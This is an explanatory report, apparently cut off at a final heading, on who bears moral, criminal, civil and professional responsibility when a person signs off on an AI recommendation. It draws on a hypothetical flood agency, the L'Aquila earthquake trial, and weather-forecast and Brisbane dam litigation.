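# Who bears responsibility when a human signs off on an AI-generated recommendation

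## What a sign-off is and which kinds of responsibility attach to it

A sign-off is a person's approval that turns an AI system's recommendation into a decision or an action. For example, a radiologist confirms a finding that software has marked on a scan, or a recruiter accepts a machine's ranking of applicants. Organisations require this approval largely because they worry about errors and bias in the software, and lawmakers now expect it too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. The question of responsibility arises when a person approves a wrong recommendation and someone is harmed as a result.

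Three parties might then have to answer. The developer is the company that builds the AI system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the working conditions around it, such as how many recommendations arrive per hour and what else staff have to do. The reviewer is the person who signs off. These roles can overlap. For example, a doctor in solo practice who buys a diagnostic tool is both deployer and reviewer.

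### An invented flood agency

In a hypothetical case, a flood agency has bought an AI system that recommends whether to warn residents, one river section at a time. The system makes 120 recommendations in an 8-hour shift. One duty officer must approve each of them and spends a median of 20 seconds on it, because other duties the agency has assigned fill the rest of the shift. One night the system wrongly recommends no warning for one section. The officer approves the recommendation, and a flood there causes €10 million in losses.

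An officer with nothing else to do would have four minutes for each recommendation. If the average time is close to the median, reviewing takes about 40 of the 480 minutes, and the agency has assigned the other 440 to other things. So the 20 seconds are largely the agency's doing. The approval is also unusual because the officer is approving that nothing should happen, and on an ordinary night nobody outside the control room would notice it.

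### Blame, guilt, liability and discipline

Someone who calls the officer responsible for the flood may mean any of four things, and a person can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others.

Moral blame is the most familiar kind of responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would deserve anger and punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person helped to cause the outcome, could know what might follow, and was free to act otherwise.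 The duty officer's approval was plainly part of the chain of events. The argument will be about what the officer could know after 20 seconds, and how free the officer was to take longer.

Criminal guilt requires an offence defined by law, and the state imposes the punishment. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, sat at the wheel. When *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described the case, the driver still faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

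Civil liability uses money to shift a loss from the person who suffered it to someone who ought to bear it. For example, in the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses, and numerous lawsuits against its manufacturer followed.

Licensing bodies handle professional discipline. They can reprimand, suspend or expel a member who breaks the profession's rules, whether or not anyone was harmed. For example, an engineering board can suspend an engineer for sealing drawings she never checked, even if the bridge is sound.

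### Negligence and product liability

Civil claims after an accident often rely on negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In common-law countries such as the United States, the claimant has to prove four elements. European systems usually have three (damage, fault and a causal link), as Botero Arcila explains in *AI Liability in Europe*, but the requirements are much the same in substance.

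- Duty: the defendant owed the victim some care in the first place. This is far from automatic for a public body whose mistake consisted of staying silent.
- Breach: the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful person in the same role would have done. For the officer the yardstick is a careful duty officer with the same screen and the same shift. For the agency it is a careful agency, which might have arranged the shift differently.
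- Causation: the usual test is but-for causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act or omission complained of. Suppose the officer had taken four minutes. If the screen showed only the recommendation and no other evidence, the longer look would have changed nothing, and the claim against the officer fails however hasty the approval was. Nor does a warning hold back a river. The residents would also have to show that they could have moved their cars and stock in time.
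- Damage: the victim suffered an actual loss, here the €10 million. A wrong recommendation on a night when the river stays in its banks supports no claim in negligence, though a licensing body might still take an interest.

Under strict product liability, the manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defect, and the victim need not prove that anybody was careless. Botero Arcila analyses a 2022 proposal to extend the European version of this rule to software, including AI systems; the EU adopted a revised directive in 2024. The proposal covered harm to natural persons only, so a company could not have used it to claim for a flooded warehouse. The rule applies to the developer, not the duty officer. The claimant still has to prove a defect, and one wrong recommendation is weak evidence of one, because even a very good flood-forecasting system will sometimes be wrong.

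### Too many people to blame

These rules leave open which of the three parties should pay or take the blame. Researchers have studied why the answer tends to be unsatisfactory, and the oldest of this work concerns government. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them, which is known as the problem of many hands.

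The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, quotes her remark that the most obvious and immediate causes of a mishap often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". At the flood agency, the officer's approval is the most visible cause of the missing warning, but whoever drew up the duty roster decided how long an approval could take. Machine learning involves more people, because one group collects the data, another chooses and trains the model, and both may build on a model that a different company released for general use. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem. But Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so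 a search for the one faulty part may find none.

Thompson did not conclude that individuals escape responsibility. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rebuts excuses common in organisations, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse worked for one official, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. The plain but-for test has the same weakness, since it clears everyone whenever a colleague would have done the same thing. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of any other act sufficient to bring it about.

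Ignorance is another excuse, but it fails if the person was ignorant on purpose or through negligence. A manager can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. The head of the flood agency could not have known which of the 120 hurried approvals would go wrong, but could have guessed that some would let an error through. Thompson also saw a limit to this reasoning, because the harm an organisation does can exceed anything its members did individually. He therefore wanted named people to answer for the organisation's design.

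### Nobody to blame

In the problem of many hands, some people are responsible, but it is hard to work out who did what. Matthias (2004) went further in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that with machines that learn, there may be no responsible person.

Matthias argues that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, and this passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither party can predict its behaviour. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive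 misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. Matthias thinks it unjust to blame the manufacturer, who could not have predicted this.

The obvious reply is to require a sign-off, in which a human expert checks each output and takes responsibility for it. Matthias objected to this in a footnote about software that looks for lung cancer cells. He wrote that the software was meant for places with no expert, and that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. This overlooks that deployers can have both, as many now do, and keep the machine worth buying by making the check quick. Still, he identified a real difficulty, because a check thorough enough to justify full responsibility may take nearly as much work as doing the task by hand.

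Lauwaert and Oimann dispute the premise about control. Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during a seizure. The driver has no control at the moment of the accident, but most people would still hold the driver responsible for knowingly taking the risk. By the same reasoning, they argue, someone who uses an unpredictable machine is responsible for the kinds of accident that such machines foreseeably cause. They concede that a responsibility gap can remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

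The objection is convincing for the flood agency, because a missed flood is one of the most foreseeable errors. But it applies more strongly to the managers, who chose the system and the shifts, than to the duty officer, who, unlike the driver, had no such choice. The officer is more like the soldier in another of Lauwaert and Oimann's cases, who orders a drone to fire based on wrong information from the drone. They judge this soldier less responsible than one who used a pistol, but still responsible to some degree. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

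### The wrong person to blame

Because a sign-off attaches a name to every approval, people will probably find someone to blame. The greater danger is that the person who signed will take blame that belongs elsewhere. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning a human operator who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected.

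One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Newspapers reported human error. The Uber crash followed a similar course. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the driver. Investigators later reported that the car was a modified Volvo, and that the Volvo's safety features did not work while Uber's software was driving. With them on, the car would probably have stopped before it reached the pedestrian.

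Operators are not always blamed in this way. In the Therac-25 accidents they had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press covered the accidents, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. A flood would be such an accident, and there would be a record of the officer's approval.

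This mechanism is credible, but nobody has a good measure of how common it is. Elish studied how the press and official reports described a few famous accidents, and she says her subject is public perception, not legal liability. On the law, Botero Arcila cites American scholars who say courts tend to hold the human in the loop liable, and a European expert group that found a similar assumption in national laws, that the person at the front end has full control. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related condition, "nominal responsibility", in which the person who is responsible on paper lacks the authority to intervene. The study drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, but only six passages in them concerned this condition.

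### Why forecasters are a useful comparison

Long before AI, courts and professional bodies were judging people who give advice about risk, including weather forecasters, flood engineers and the scientists whom Italian judges first convicted and then acquitted over the L'Aquila earthquake. Such advice resembles an AI recommendation in that it is uncertain, somebody else usually decides what to do about it, and people judge it after the harm, when the right answer looks obvious. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 10% and advises against a warning. If the figure is right, a flood will follow one time in ten, and each time the forecaster will look careless to the people affected. A fair judge has to ask what the forecaster had reason to believe beforehand. The judge also has to assess a wrong AI recommendation, and the person who approved it, on the information available at the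 time.

Even the human role fits imperfectly, because the duty officer both receives advice from the system and advises the public by issuing or withholding a warning. Cases about advisers and cases about the officials who relied on them are therefore both relevant to the officer.

The comparison fails outright when it comes to what a judgment can do to the adviser. A forecaster may have a licence and a reputation to lose and can fear going to court, none of which is true of an AI model. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI systems cannot stand as defendants, go to prison or learn from sanctions. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likewise describes them as objects under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and compares them to dogs, which can injure people but cannot be liable for it. A verdict against a forecaster can change how that forecaster and others work, for better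 or worse, but a verdict about an AI recommendation changes the model only if the developer or the deployer has a reason to change it. They have little reason to do so if the whole penalty falls on the duty officer.

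## How responsibility was traced in the L'Aquila earthquake trial

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, a city in a seismic area of central Italy. Prosecutors later charged seven men with manslaughter over an expert meeting held six days before the earthquake. The trial court convicted all seven. The appeal court upheld only one conviction and Italy's highest court agreed, largely because both took a different view from the trial court of who had analysed the danger, who had decided what to do about it and who had spoken to the public. Anyone dividing responsibility for an approved AI recommendation also has to begin by establishing who did the analysis, who made the decision and who communicated it.

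### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Small tremors had been shaking the area for months. In *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, a legal commentary on the three judgments, Crispi (2018) counts about 50 tremors in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Meanwhile, Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a strong earthquake from his measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Geologists dismissed his method, but he alarmed many residents. On 30 March a tremor of magnitude 4.1 drove people into the streets, and many spent the night outdoors. That same day, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no further tremors.

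Guido Bertolaso, who led the national disaster agency, the Civil Protection Department, then called a meeting of its scientific advisory panel, the Major Risks Commission. The commission usually met in Rome, but this meeting was in L'Aquila, with the press outside. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013) recounts a wiretapped phone call in which Bertolaso told a local official that the meeting was "more of a media operation", meant to reassure the public.

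A few minutes before the meeting on 31 March, Bertolaso's deputy Bernardo De Bernardinis gave an interview to a local television station. According to the transcript in the trial judge's written reasons, the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), he said that the scientists would assess the tremors and that he was an operations man. But he also said that there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because of a continuous discharge of energy. This reflects the idea that small earthquakes use up strain that might otherwise produce a large one, which most seismologists dispute, according to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed*. The journalist then suggested a good glass of wine in the meantime, and De Bernardinis agreed, specifying a Montepulciano, though many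 later accounts present the wine as his own advice.

The meeting lasted about an hour. De Bernardinis took part, along with six scientists and engineers who would later stand trial. Enzo Boschi, president of the national geophysics institute, thought an earthquake like the one that razed the city in 1703 was unlikely to come soon, though he did not rule it out. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who was acting president of the commission, thought magnitudes were very unlikely to grow within a swarm, a cluster of small earthquakes. He added that a large earthquake would hit the area sooner or later.

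Barberi also asked his colleagues about the discharge of energy, which he had heard Bertolaso mention to the press. Witnesses disagreed about how they responded. The official who took the minutes testified that the scientists discussed the swarm but not the idea of a discharge. A regional politician remembered one of the experts endorsing the idea and nobody objecting, but could not remember which expert it was.

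Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist from the nearby region of Molise, sat in on the meeting and telephoned his superior afterwards to say he disagreed. He pointed out that a week earlier, before the magnitude 4 tremor, the experts could have used the same reasoning to treat magnitude 2.8 as the maximum. He asked how anyone could know whether a magnitude 5 would come the following week.

At the press conference after the meeting, De Bernardinis did not correct what he had said in his interview, and added that he expected no tremor stronger than those already felt. Many families in L'Aquila had a custom of leaving the house after a strong tremor in case a worse one followed. Two smaller shocks came on the night of 5 April, at 22:48 and 00:39, and some people who would once have gone out stayed in bed. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 03:32.

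### The trial court convicts all seven

In October 2012 a single judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven defendants of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He also ordered them to pay damages and costs of roughly $10.2 million.

Billi based the defendants' duty on a 1992 law that gave the commission the tasks of "prediction" and "prevention". He accepted that nobody can predict an earthquake, but held that the experts could have assessed the risk from the area's seismic history, the weakness of its buildings and the number of people exposed. He found that they had instead assessed it superficially and given the public incomplete and contradictory information. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* summarises one of Billi's arguments: if science cannot predict earthquakes, it cannot predict their absence either.

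The judge treated the defendants as one body instead of distinguishing them by what each had said. He attributed De Bernardinis's television interview to all of them, even though De Bernardinis gave it before the meeting, because he found the same ideas in the minutes. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, he also thought their "conscious and uncritical" participation in Bertolaso's media operation increased their guilt.

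This was a weak basis for convicting the scientists. Barberi had raised the discharge of energy as a question, and the person taking notes heard no scientist endorse the idea. The 1992 law also stated the commission's purpose but not how a careful member should carry out an assessment. Italy rewrote the definition of prediction in May 2012, during the trial. Scotti thinks the new wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction if it had applied in 2009.

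### How the judge proved why people stayed indoors

For a manslaughter conviction, the prosecution had to show that the defendants had been careless and that their statements had caused particular people's deaths. The indictment therefore named only 37 of the dead, along with five injured survivors. Billi found a causal link for 29 of the deaths and four of the injured.

He asked three things about each person, as Scotti explains:

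- How had the person behaved during earlier tremors?
- Did the person know what the experts had reportedly concluded?
- Did the person behave differently after learning it?

The answers came from survivors and from the relatives and friends of the dead. Il Centro's *Inchiesta Grandi rischi* reports that survivors from a student residence testified to running outside at every tremor before the reassurances. One of the newspaper's editors testified that he had felt certain no stronger shock would come and had not told his family to leave the house that night.

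The judge excluded victims who had stayed indoors for unrelated reasons and those whom the usual precaution would not have saved. For example, one elderly woman could not spend long outdoors, so during earlier tremors she had slept near her front door. Her roof collapsed so suddenly that she would have died even there. The judge was applying the but-for test, so proof about L'Aquila's residents in general could not have established causation for individual victims.

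Italian criminal courts also require a general rule connecting cause and effect, which can be a scientific law or, failing that, common experience. Billi relied on a report by the anthropologist Antonello Ciccozzi, who used a theory of "social representations" to argue that statements by scientific authorities shape how a community understands a danger and therefore how it behaves. Critics whom Crispi cites found this circular, because Ciccozzi had worked from the witnesses' accounts in this case and Billi then used his theory to explain the behaviour those witnesses described. But Billi thought common experience of how people respond to authority led to the same result.

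The defence argued that the residents had freely chosen to stay inside, and that this choice broke the causal chain. Billi replied that a choice based on incomplete and untrue information was not really free. Alessandra Galluccio, one of the legal scholars Crispi draws on, objected that he was confusing causation with fault. Information can cause someone to act whether it is true or false, as long as they believe it and treat it as a reason. The falsehood matters when a court decides whether the speaker was careless.

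### The appeal court separates the speakers

On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges cleared the six scientists and engineers. They reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which he would serve only if he committed another crime. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the judges convicted him over 13 deaths and acquitted him over the other 16.

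The judges held that the meeting had not been an official session of the commission, so each man was responsible for his own statements. They also found that the 1992 law set no specific rules of care, because it did not prescribe how a scientist should reach an assessment. The scientists could therefore be faulted only for ordinary carelessness, which the judges assessed against the best seismology available in 2009. They found no evidence that a different assessment had been possible, and nothing reassuring in the scientists' opinions.

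The appeal court also found that the scientists had no duty to inform the public, because the letter calling them to the meeting did not mention communication and they believed they were advising the Civil Protection Department. This is open to dispute, since Scotti's account of the agenda includes advice on how to warn the population. One of the scientists had spoken on television, but he said only that earthquakes were unpredictable, and no witness named his remarks as a reason for staying indoors.

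De Bernardinis was in a different position because he held the department's power to inform the public and had used it. The court found him careless for speaking about seismology, which was not his field, without waiting for the experts, and for reassuring people without any basis. A careful official would have listened to the experts and then reported what they said.

On causation, the judges rejected Ciccozzi's theory because nobody had properly tested it. They relied instead on the common experience that people tend to act on official statements with scientific backing, and then checked each victim's case individually. The evidence had to show that the victim had a settled habit of going outside, encountered De Bernardinis's words directly, understood them as reassuring, and changed their behaviour as a result. The requirement of direct contact probably accounts for at least some of the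 16 acquittals. Under Billi's approach, a reassurance from anyone at the meeting counted against everyone there.

The proof depended on De Bernardinis having interrupted something people were already doing, because their past behaviour was evidence of what they would have done without the interview. Proof would be harder for the residents in the hypothetical flood. A missing warning would not have interrupted a habit, so they would have to prove how they would have reacted to a message they never received.

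### The Court of Cassation confirms the result

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, upheld both the acquittals and the conviction on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the geophysics institute that Boschi had led. The court filed its reasons the following March. It accepted that a careless statement can cause a death by influencing the victim's decision. To prove this, a court must first identify a regular pattern in how people respond to statements of that kind, then verify with evidence that the victim responded that way. Showing that the statement was dangerous in the abstract is not enough.

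Crispi thinks the appeal court's approach, which the Court of Cassation approved, was still incomplete. The appeal court showed that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would feel reassured, but manslaughter requires that he could have foreseen their deaths. Crispi questions how he could have foreseen them when the judges agreed that earthquakes are unpredictable. In Crispi's view, the judges treated an event that nobody could rule out as if it were foreseeable.

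This objection is weaker than it looks. De Bernardinis did not need to know when an earthquake would come to see the danger of telling people that none would. People customarily went outside because they could not know whether an earthquake was coming, and he gave them a reason to stop. Crispi also notes that De Bernardinis had described himself as an operations man, so attentive viewers should have known that he was not speaking for the commission. But in the same interview he attributed his main claim to the scientific community, which largely cancels the disclaimer.

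The jurist Domenico Notaro criticises the choice of defendant more persuasively. In a round table on the ruling, published as *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), he argues that criminal law is poorly suited to failures of organisation because it requires an individual to blame. He approves of the court's retreat from an earlier landslide ruling, under which officials were expected to assume the most destructive outcome possible, but he doubts that this keeps the standard of care within reasonable limits.

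De Bernardinis had real authority and chose his own words, so he was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. Still, he delivered the message, and his was the only one of the seven convictions to survive. His superior, Bertolaso, had planned the meeting as reassurance before any expert spoke. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial in September 2016 (AGI, 2016), so nobody was left criminally guilty for arranging the message.

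### Did the trial punish science?

Nobody in the L'Aquila trial was accused of failing to predict the earthquake. De Marchi (2013), in *La sentenza di L'Aquila riaccende il dibattito sul rapporto tra scienza*, remarks that Judge Billi repeated this to the point of tedium. Much of the scientific community thought otherwise in 2012. Robert May, a former president of the Royal Society, compared the verdict to the persecution of Galileo, and others protested that the court had jailed seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake.

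A narrower version of the complaint is sound. Billi convicted the scientists partly because he found their assessment inadequate, but he appointed no independent experts to establish what a competent seismologist could have concluded. Crispi quotes a description of the proceedings as a trial of science without science. The appeal court corrected this by asking whether the experts' statements were scientifically defensible, and concluded that they were.

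Others, including David Ropeik, who writes about risk perception, argued that the trial punished poor communication. In Scientific American's *The L Aquila Verdict*, Ropeik blamed De Bernardinis for describing the experts' discussion inaccurately and the scientists for leaving town without speaking to a frightened public. The final judgments support his criticism of De Bernardinis, with one correction. De Bernardinis gave the interview before the meeting, so he was crediting scientists with a conclusion that the commission had not yet met to consider, rather than misdescribing its discussion.

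Ropeik's argument and the final judgments differ on the scientists' silence. The appeal court held that the scientists had no legal duty to inform the public, but they could still be criticized on moral and professional grounds. The Times Higher Education article cites a calculation that the swarm had raised the short-term chance of a strong earthquake about a hundredfold, though only to around 0.1%. The experts could have said that the risk had risen sharply but remained low, which would have been hard to mistake for an all-clear. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the acquittals were appropriate because the analysis was technically correct, but she told Physics World that seismologists must take responsibility for how others receive their information.

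### Damages and the victims' own share

Some victims' relatives collected provisional damages after the 2012 convictions. Blitz Quotidiano's *L'Aquila, Protezione civile a terremotati restituiteci 78 mln di euro* reported that after the appeal court acquitted the scientists, the state wrote to relatives asking for the money back and enclosed payment instructions.

Separate cases concerned the buildings. A criminal court gave four-year prison sentences to the technicians responsible for restoring a student dormitory where eight students died. In October 2022 a civil court divided the blame for the collapse of an apartment building in Via Campo di Fossa, which killed 24 people. It assigned 40% to the builder, who had since died and whose heirs were the defendants, and 15% each to two government ministries that had failed in their oversight. ANSA's *Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling blames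 victims* (2022) also reports that the court dismissed the claim against the city council.

The court assigned the remaining 30% to the victims themselves because it considered it careless of them not to go outside after the second of the two shocks that night, according to VelvetMag (2022). In 2024, judges in L'Aquila went further in a case about seven students who died. They attributed the deaths to the students' own decisions, refused compensation and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in legal costs, L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports.

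These rulings are difficult to reconcile with the criminal case. Six of the 29 people whom Billi found to have stayed indoors because of the reassurances died in Via Campo di Fossa. A court can consistently hold that an official misled a victim and that the victim was also careless, because a death can have several causes. But blaming the victim for trusting the official makes less sense the more reasonable that trust was. The mother of one woman who died in the earthquake made a similar point, saying the 2022 ruling was especially surprising because experts had played down the danger.

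### From L'Aquila to an AI sign-off

At L'Aquila, the analysts and the advisers were mostly the same people. An AI developer's system likewise does both jobs, assessing the data and recommending what to do. De Bernardinis is the closest equivalent of the reviewer, because he gave the public what was supposedly the experts' view. Unlike a duty officer, however, he also had some of the deployer's authority. The residents decided for themselves whether to go outside, whereas someone harmed by an AI-assisted decision may have had no decision to make.

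| Role at L'Aquila | Who held it | Closest role with AI | Where the mapping is forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Boschi and the other scientists who interpreted the tremors | Developer, whose system produces the assessment | The scientists discussed this particular swarm in person and could have corrected what officials said about it. A developer rarely sees the individual case. |
| Adviser | The commission, with Barberi as acting president | Developer, whose system makes the recommendation | The experts gave opinions about the hazard, while an AI system may recommend a specific action. |
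| Spokesperson | De Bernardinis | Reviewer | He spoke before the experts had met and could have waited. The flood agency's duty officer receives a finished recommendation and has little time to question it. |
| Official | Bertolaso, as head of the Civil Protection Department | Deployer | Bertolaso wanted a particular message. A deployer may influence the result only indirectly, through workload and time. |

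## How courts have treated other forecasters, flood engineers and warning agencies

L'Aquila was a criminal case, but most people harmed by an approved AI recommendation would bring a civil claim for money. Civil courts have dealt with a missed storm, a badly timed release of water from a dam and a volcano that erupted while at its lowest alert level. The rulings are easier to reconcile by looking at what the defendant did with the forecast and how much carelessness the law excused than by looking at how wrong the forecast was.

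### Choosing the right comparison

A useful way to compare these cases is to start with what each defendant did. A forecaster who misses a storm has not made the weather worse, whereas an engineer who opens a dam's gates adds water to the river. Someone who only passes on a forecast has a different job, and can do it badly even when the forecast is right.

The legal standard matters just as much, because many countries protect public bodies from claims that would succeed against a private company. A ruling in favour of a government weather service is therefore weak support for a company that sells forecasting software. How far the case went also matters. A judge who dismisses a claim because the forecaster owed the victim no duty has not decided whether the forecaster was careful, and a trial judgment may be overturned on appeal.

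The duty officer in the invented flood agency most closely resembles the Japanese officials who left a volcano's alert level unchanged, because in both cases the harm came from a failure to issue a warning. The engineers who ran Brisbane's dams are a better guide to how courts treat several people working shifts under one set of instructions. The developer has no close match. The Weather Channel was a private forecasting company, but it broadcast to everyone and did not supply a tool to an agency.

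### A broken buoy and government discretion

On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the Sea Fever and the Fairwind, left Massachusetts for Georges Bank after hearing a National Weather Service forecast of good weather. The next day they met winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet. The Fairwind sank and three of its crew died. The Sea Fever lost a man overboard.

The forecasters had no wind data from a government buoy on Georges Bank. According to the First Circuit's appeal ruling, *Honour Brown, et al., Plaintiffs, Appellees, v. United States of America* (1986), usually known as *Brown v. United States*, a ship had apparently hit the buoy in August. Its wind readings became erratic in September, so the government stopped sending them to forecasters. Two intended replacements went adrift, and nobody attempted further repairs. In *Brown v. United States* (1984), in the U.S. District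 Court, D. Massachusetts, the families argued that the government had negligently failed to maintain the buoy, and they won damages.

The appeal judges reversed the decision without settling whether the government had been careless. US law bars claims over a federal agency's "discretionary function", meaning a choice the law leaves to the agency, even if the agency abuses that freedom. The judges held that how much to spend on forecasting is such a choice. They reasoned that if a court could fault the government over one buoy, it could also fault it over the number of computers or staff.

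They had to explain why an earlier Supreme Court case, *Indian Towing* (1955), came out the other way. In that case, the government was liable for letting a lighthouse go dark. It had advertised the lighthouse in an official list, so sailors were entitled to assume the light was working. By contrast, nobody had told the fishermen the buoy was working. They had relied on a prediction that drew on many sources of data, and the government had never guaranteed its quality.

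The distinction between a statement of fact and a prediction is sound, but it was hard on the fishermen. They could not have known that the forecast lacked this data, because the government's policy was not to announce changes in how it produced forecasts. The judges called that policy reasonable. They disagreed with another federal appeals court, which had held in 1985 that once the Coast Guard marks a hazard it must mark it properly. The *Brown* judges replied, without offering evidence, that an official who can afford only one buoy and fears being sued for not placing three might place none.

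Later courts have followed *Brown*. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief *United States Aviation Underwriters Inc v United States Opposition* cites a 2001 ruling that the same exception protected the Weather Service when it failed to warn of riptides. Courts may treat passing on a forecast differently. In *Chanon v. United States* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that the government had no duty to broadcast directly to two seamen who died, but did have to take care when it forwarded forecasts and warnings to local radio stations. By this reasoning, a federal flood agency would probably be safe from a lawsuit over choosing a cheap AI system, but an officer who approved a warning and then forgot to send it would be harder to defend.

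### A television viewer with no claim

The second American case concerned a man who drowned after rough weather threw him from a friend's fishing boat. According to the complaint, he had checked The Weather Channel that morning, which had forecast no bad weather and issued no warning for small craft. His estate sought at least $10 million. In *Brandt v. Weather Channel, Inc.* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, even assuming that everything in the complaint was true.

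The judge refused to create what he called a "forecaster's duty", holding that a broadcaster owes no duty of care to the public at large. Otherwise, farmers could sue over a forecast of no rain, and commuters over a traffic report. Liability would also discourage speech that the US Constitution protects. The viewer also had no contract with the channel.

He relied partly on *Brown*, quoting its description of a weather forecast as a "classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". But *Brown* rested on a statute that protects federal agencies, which a television company cannot use. The stronger ground is that the channel had no relationship with the viewer, but this helps an AI developer less. A developer that licenses a system to a flood agency has a contract with the agency and knows what the agency will use the system for. The residents downstream, however, would be nearly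 as remote from the developer as the viewer was from the channel.

### The Brisbane dams: four engineers and one manual

In January 2011 a flood damaged thousands of homes and businesses in Brisbane and nearby Ipswich, in the Australian state of Queensland. Wivenhoe Dam, which lies upstream, stored the region's drinking water and held back floods. Four engineers took turns deciding how much water to release from it and from the smaller Somerset Dam. Two worked for Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dams. The senior engineer worked for a contractor, SunWater, and the fourth worked for the State of Queensland.

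A manual governed the engineers' decisions. It put the safety of the dams first, then keeping water out of urban areas, then limiting disruption to rural life, for example by keeping low bridges open (Ford and Gardner, 2021, *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*). From 7 January the engineers took account of the bridges when deciding how fast to release water. The rain then exceeded the forecasts. On 9 January the forecast for the next 24 hours was 40 to 60 mm, but more than 140 mm fell. By 11 January the lake was so high that the engineers had to release water rapidly to protect the dam, while the river below was already in flood. The flow at a gauge upstream of the city reached about 10,700 cubic metres per second, compared with the manual's threshold for urban damage of 4,000.

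The owner of a flooded sporting goods shop sued the three employers on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses, claiming that the engineers had not used the weather forecasts properly. The claim did not require proof that the forecasts were wrong. The trial judge agreed with the claim. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), he found that the manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts in choosing a strategy and to put homes before bridges, and that they had done neither. The engineers had drafted the manual themselves and had failed to apply it over several days, and he did not regard these as understandable errors made under pressure.

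### The peer-opinion test

The defendants raised a defence common in professional negligence cases, the peer-opinion test. Under section 22 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a professional does not breach the duty of care by acting in a way that a significant number of respected practitioners in the field widely accept as competent practice. The test lets a profession define good practice to some extent, so a judge cannot find a doctor or engineer negligent merely for choosing one accepted method over another.

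The test did not help the dam engineers in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), decided by the Supreme Court of New South Wales. The judge looked at how flood engineers worked in Australia and overseas, and found that accepted practice everywhere included complying with the dam's manual. The engineers had departed from theirs, so they were not following any accepted practice. He therefore judged them by the ordinary standard of a reasonably competent flood engineer.

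A reviewer of AI recommendations could face the same difficulty. Many duty officers might approve recommendations after 20 seconds, but citing this as accepted practice would be a poor defence if the agency's own instructions required the officer to check the river gauges first.

### How much of the flood was the engineers' fault?

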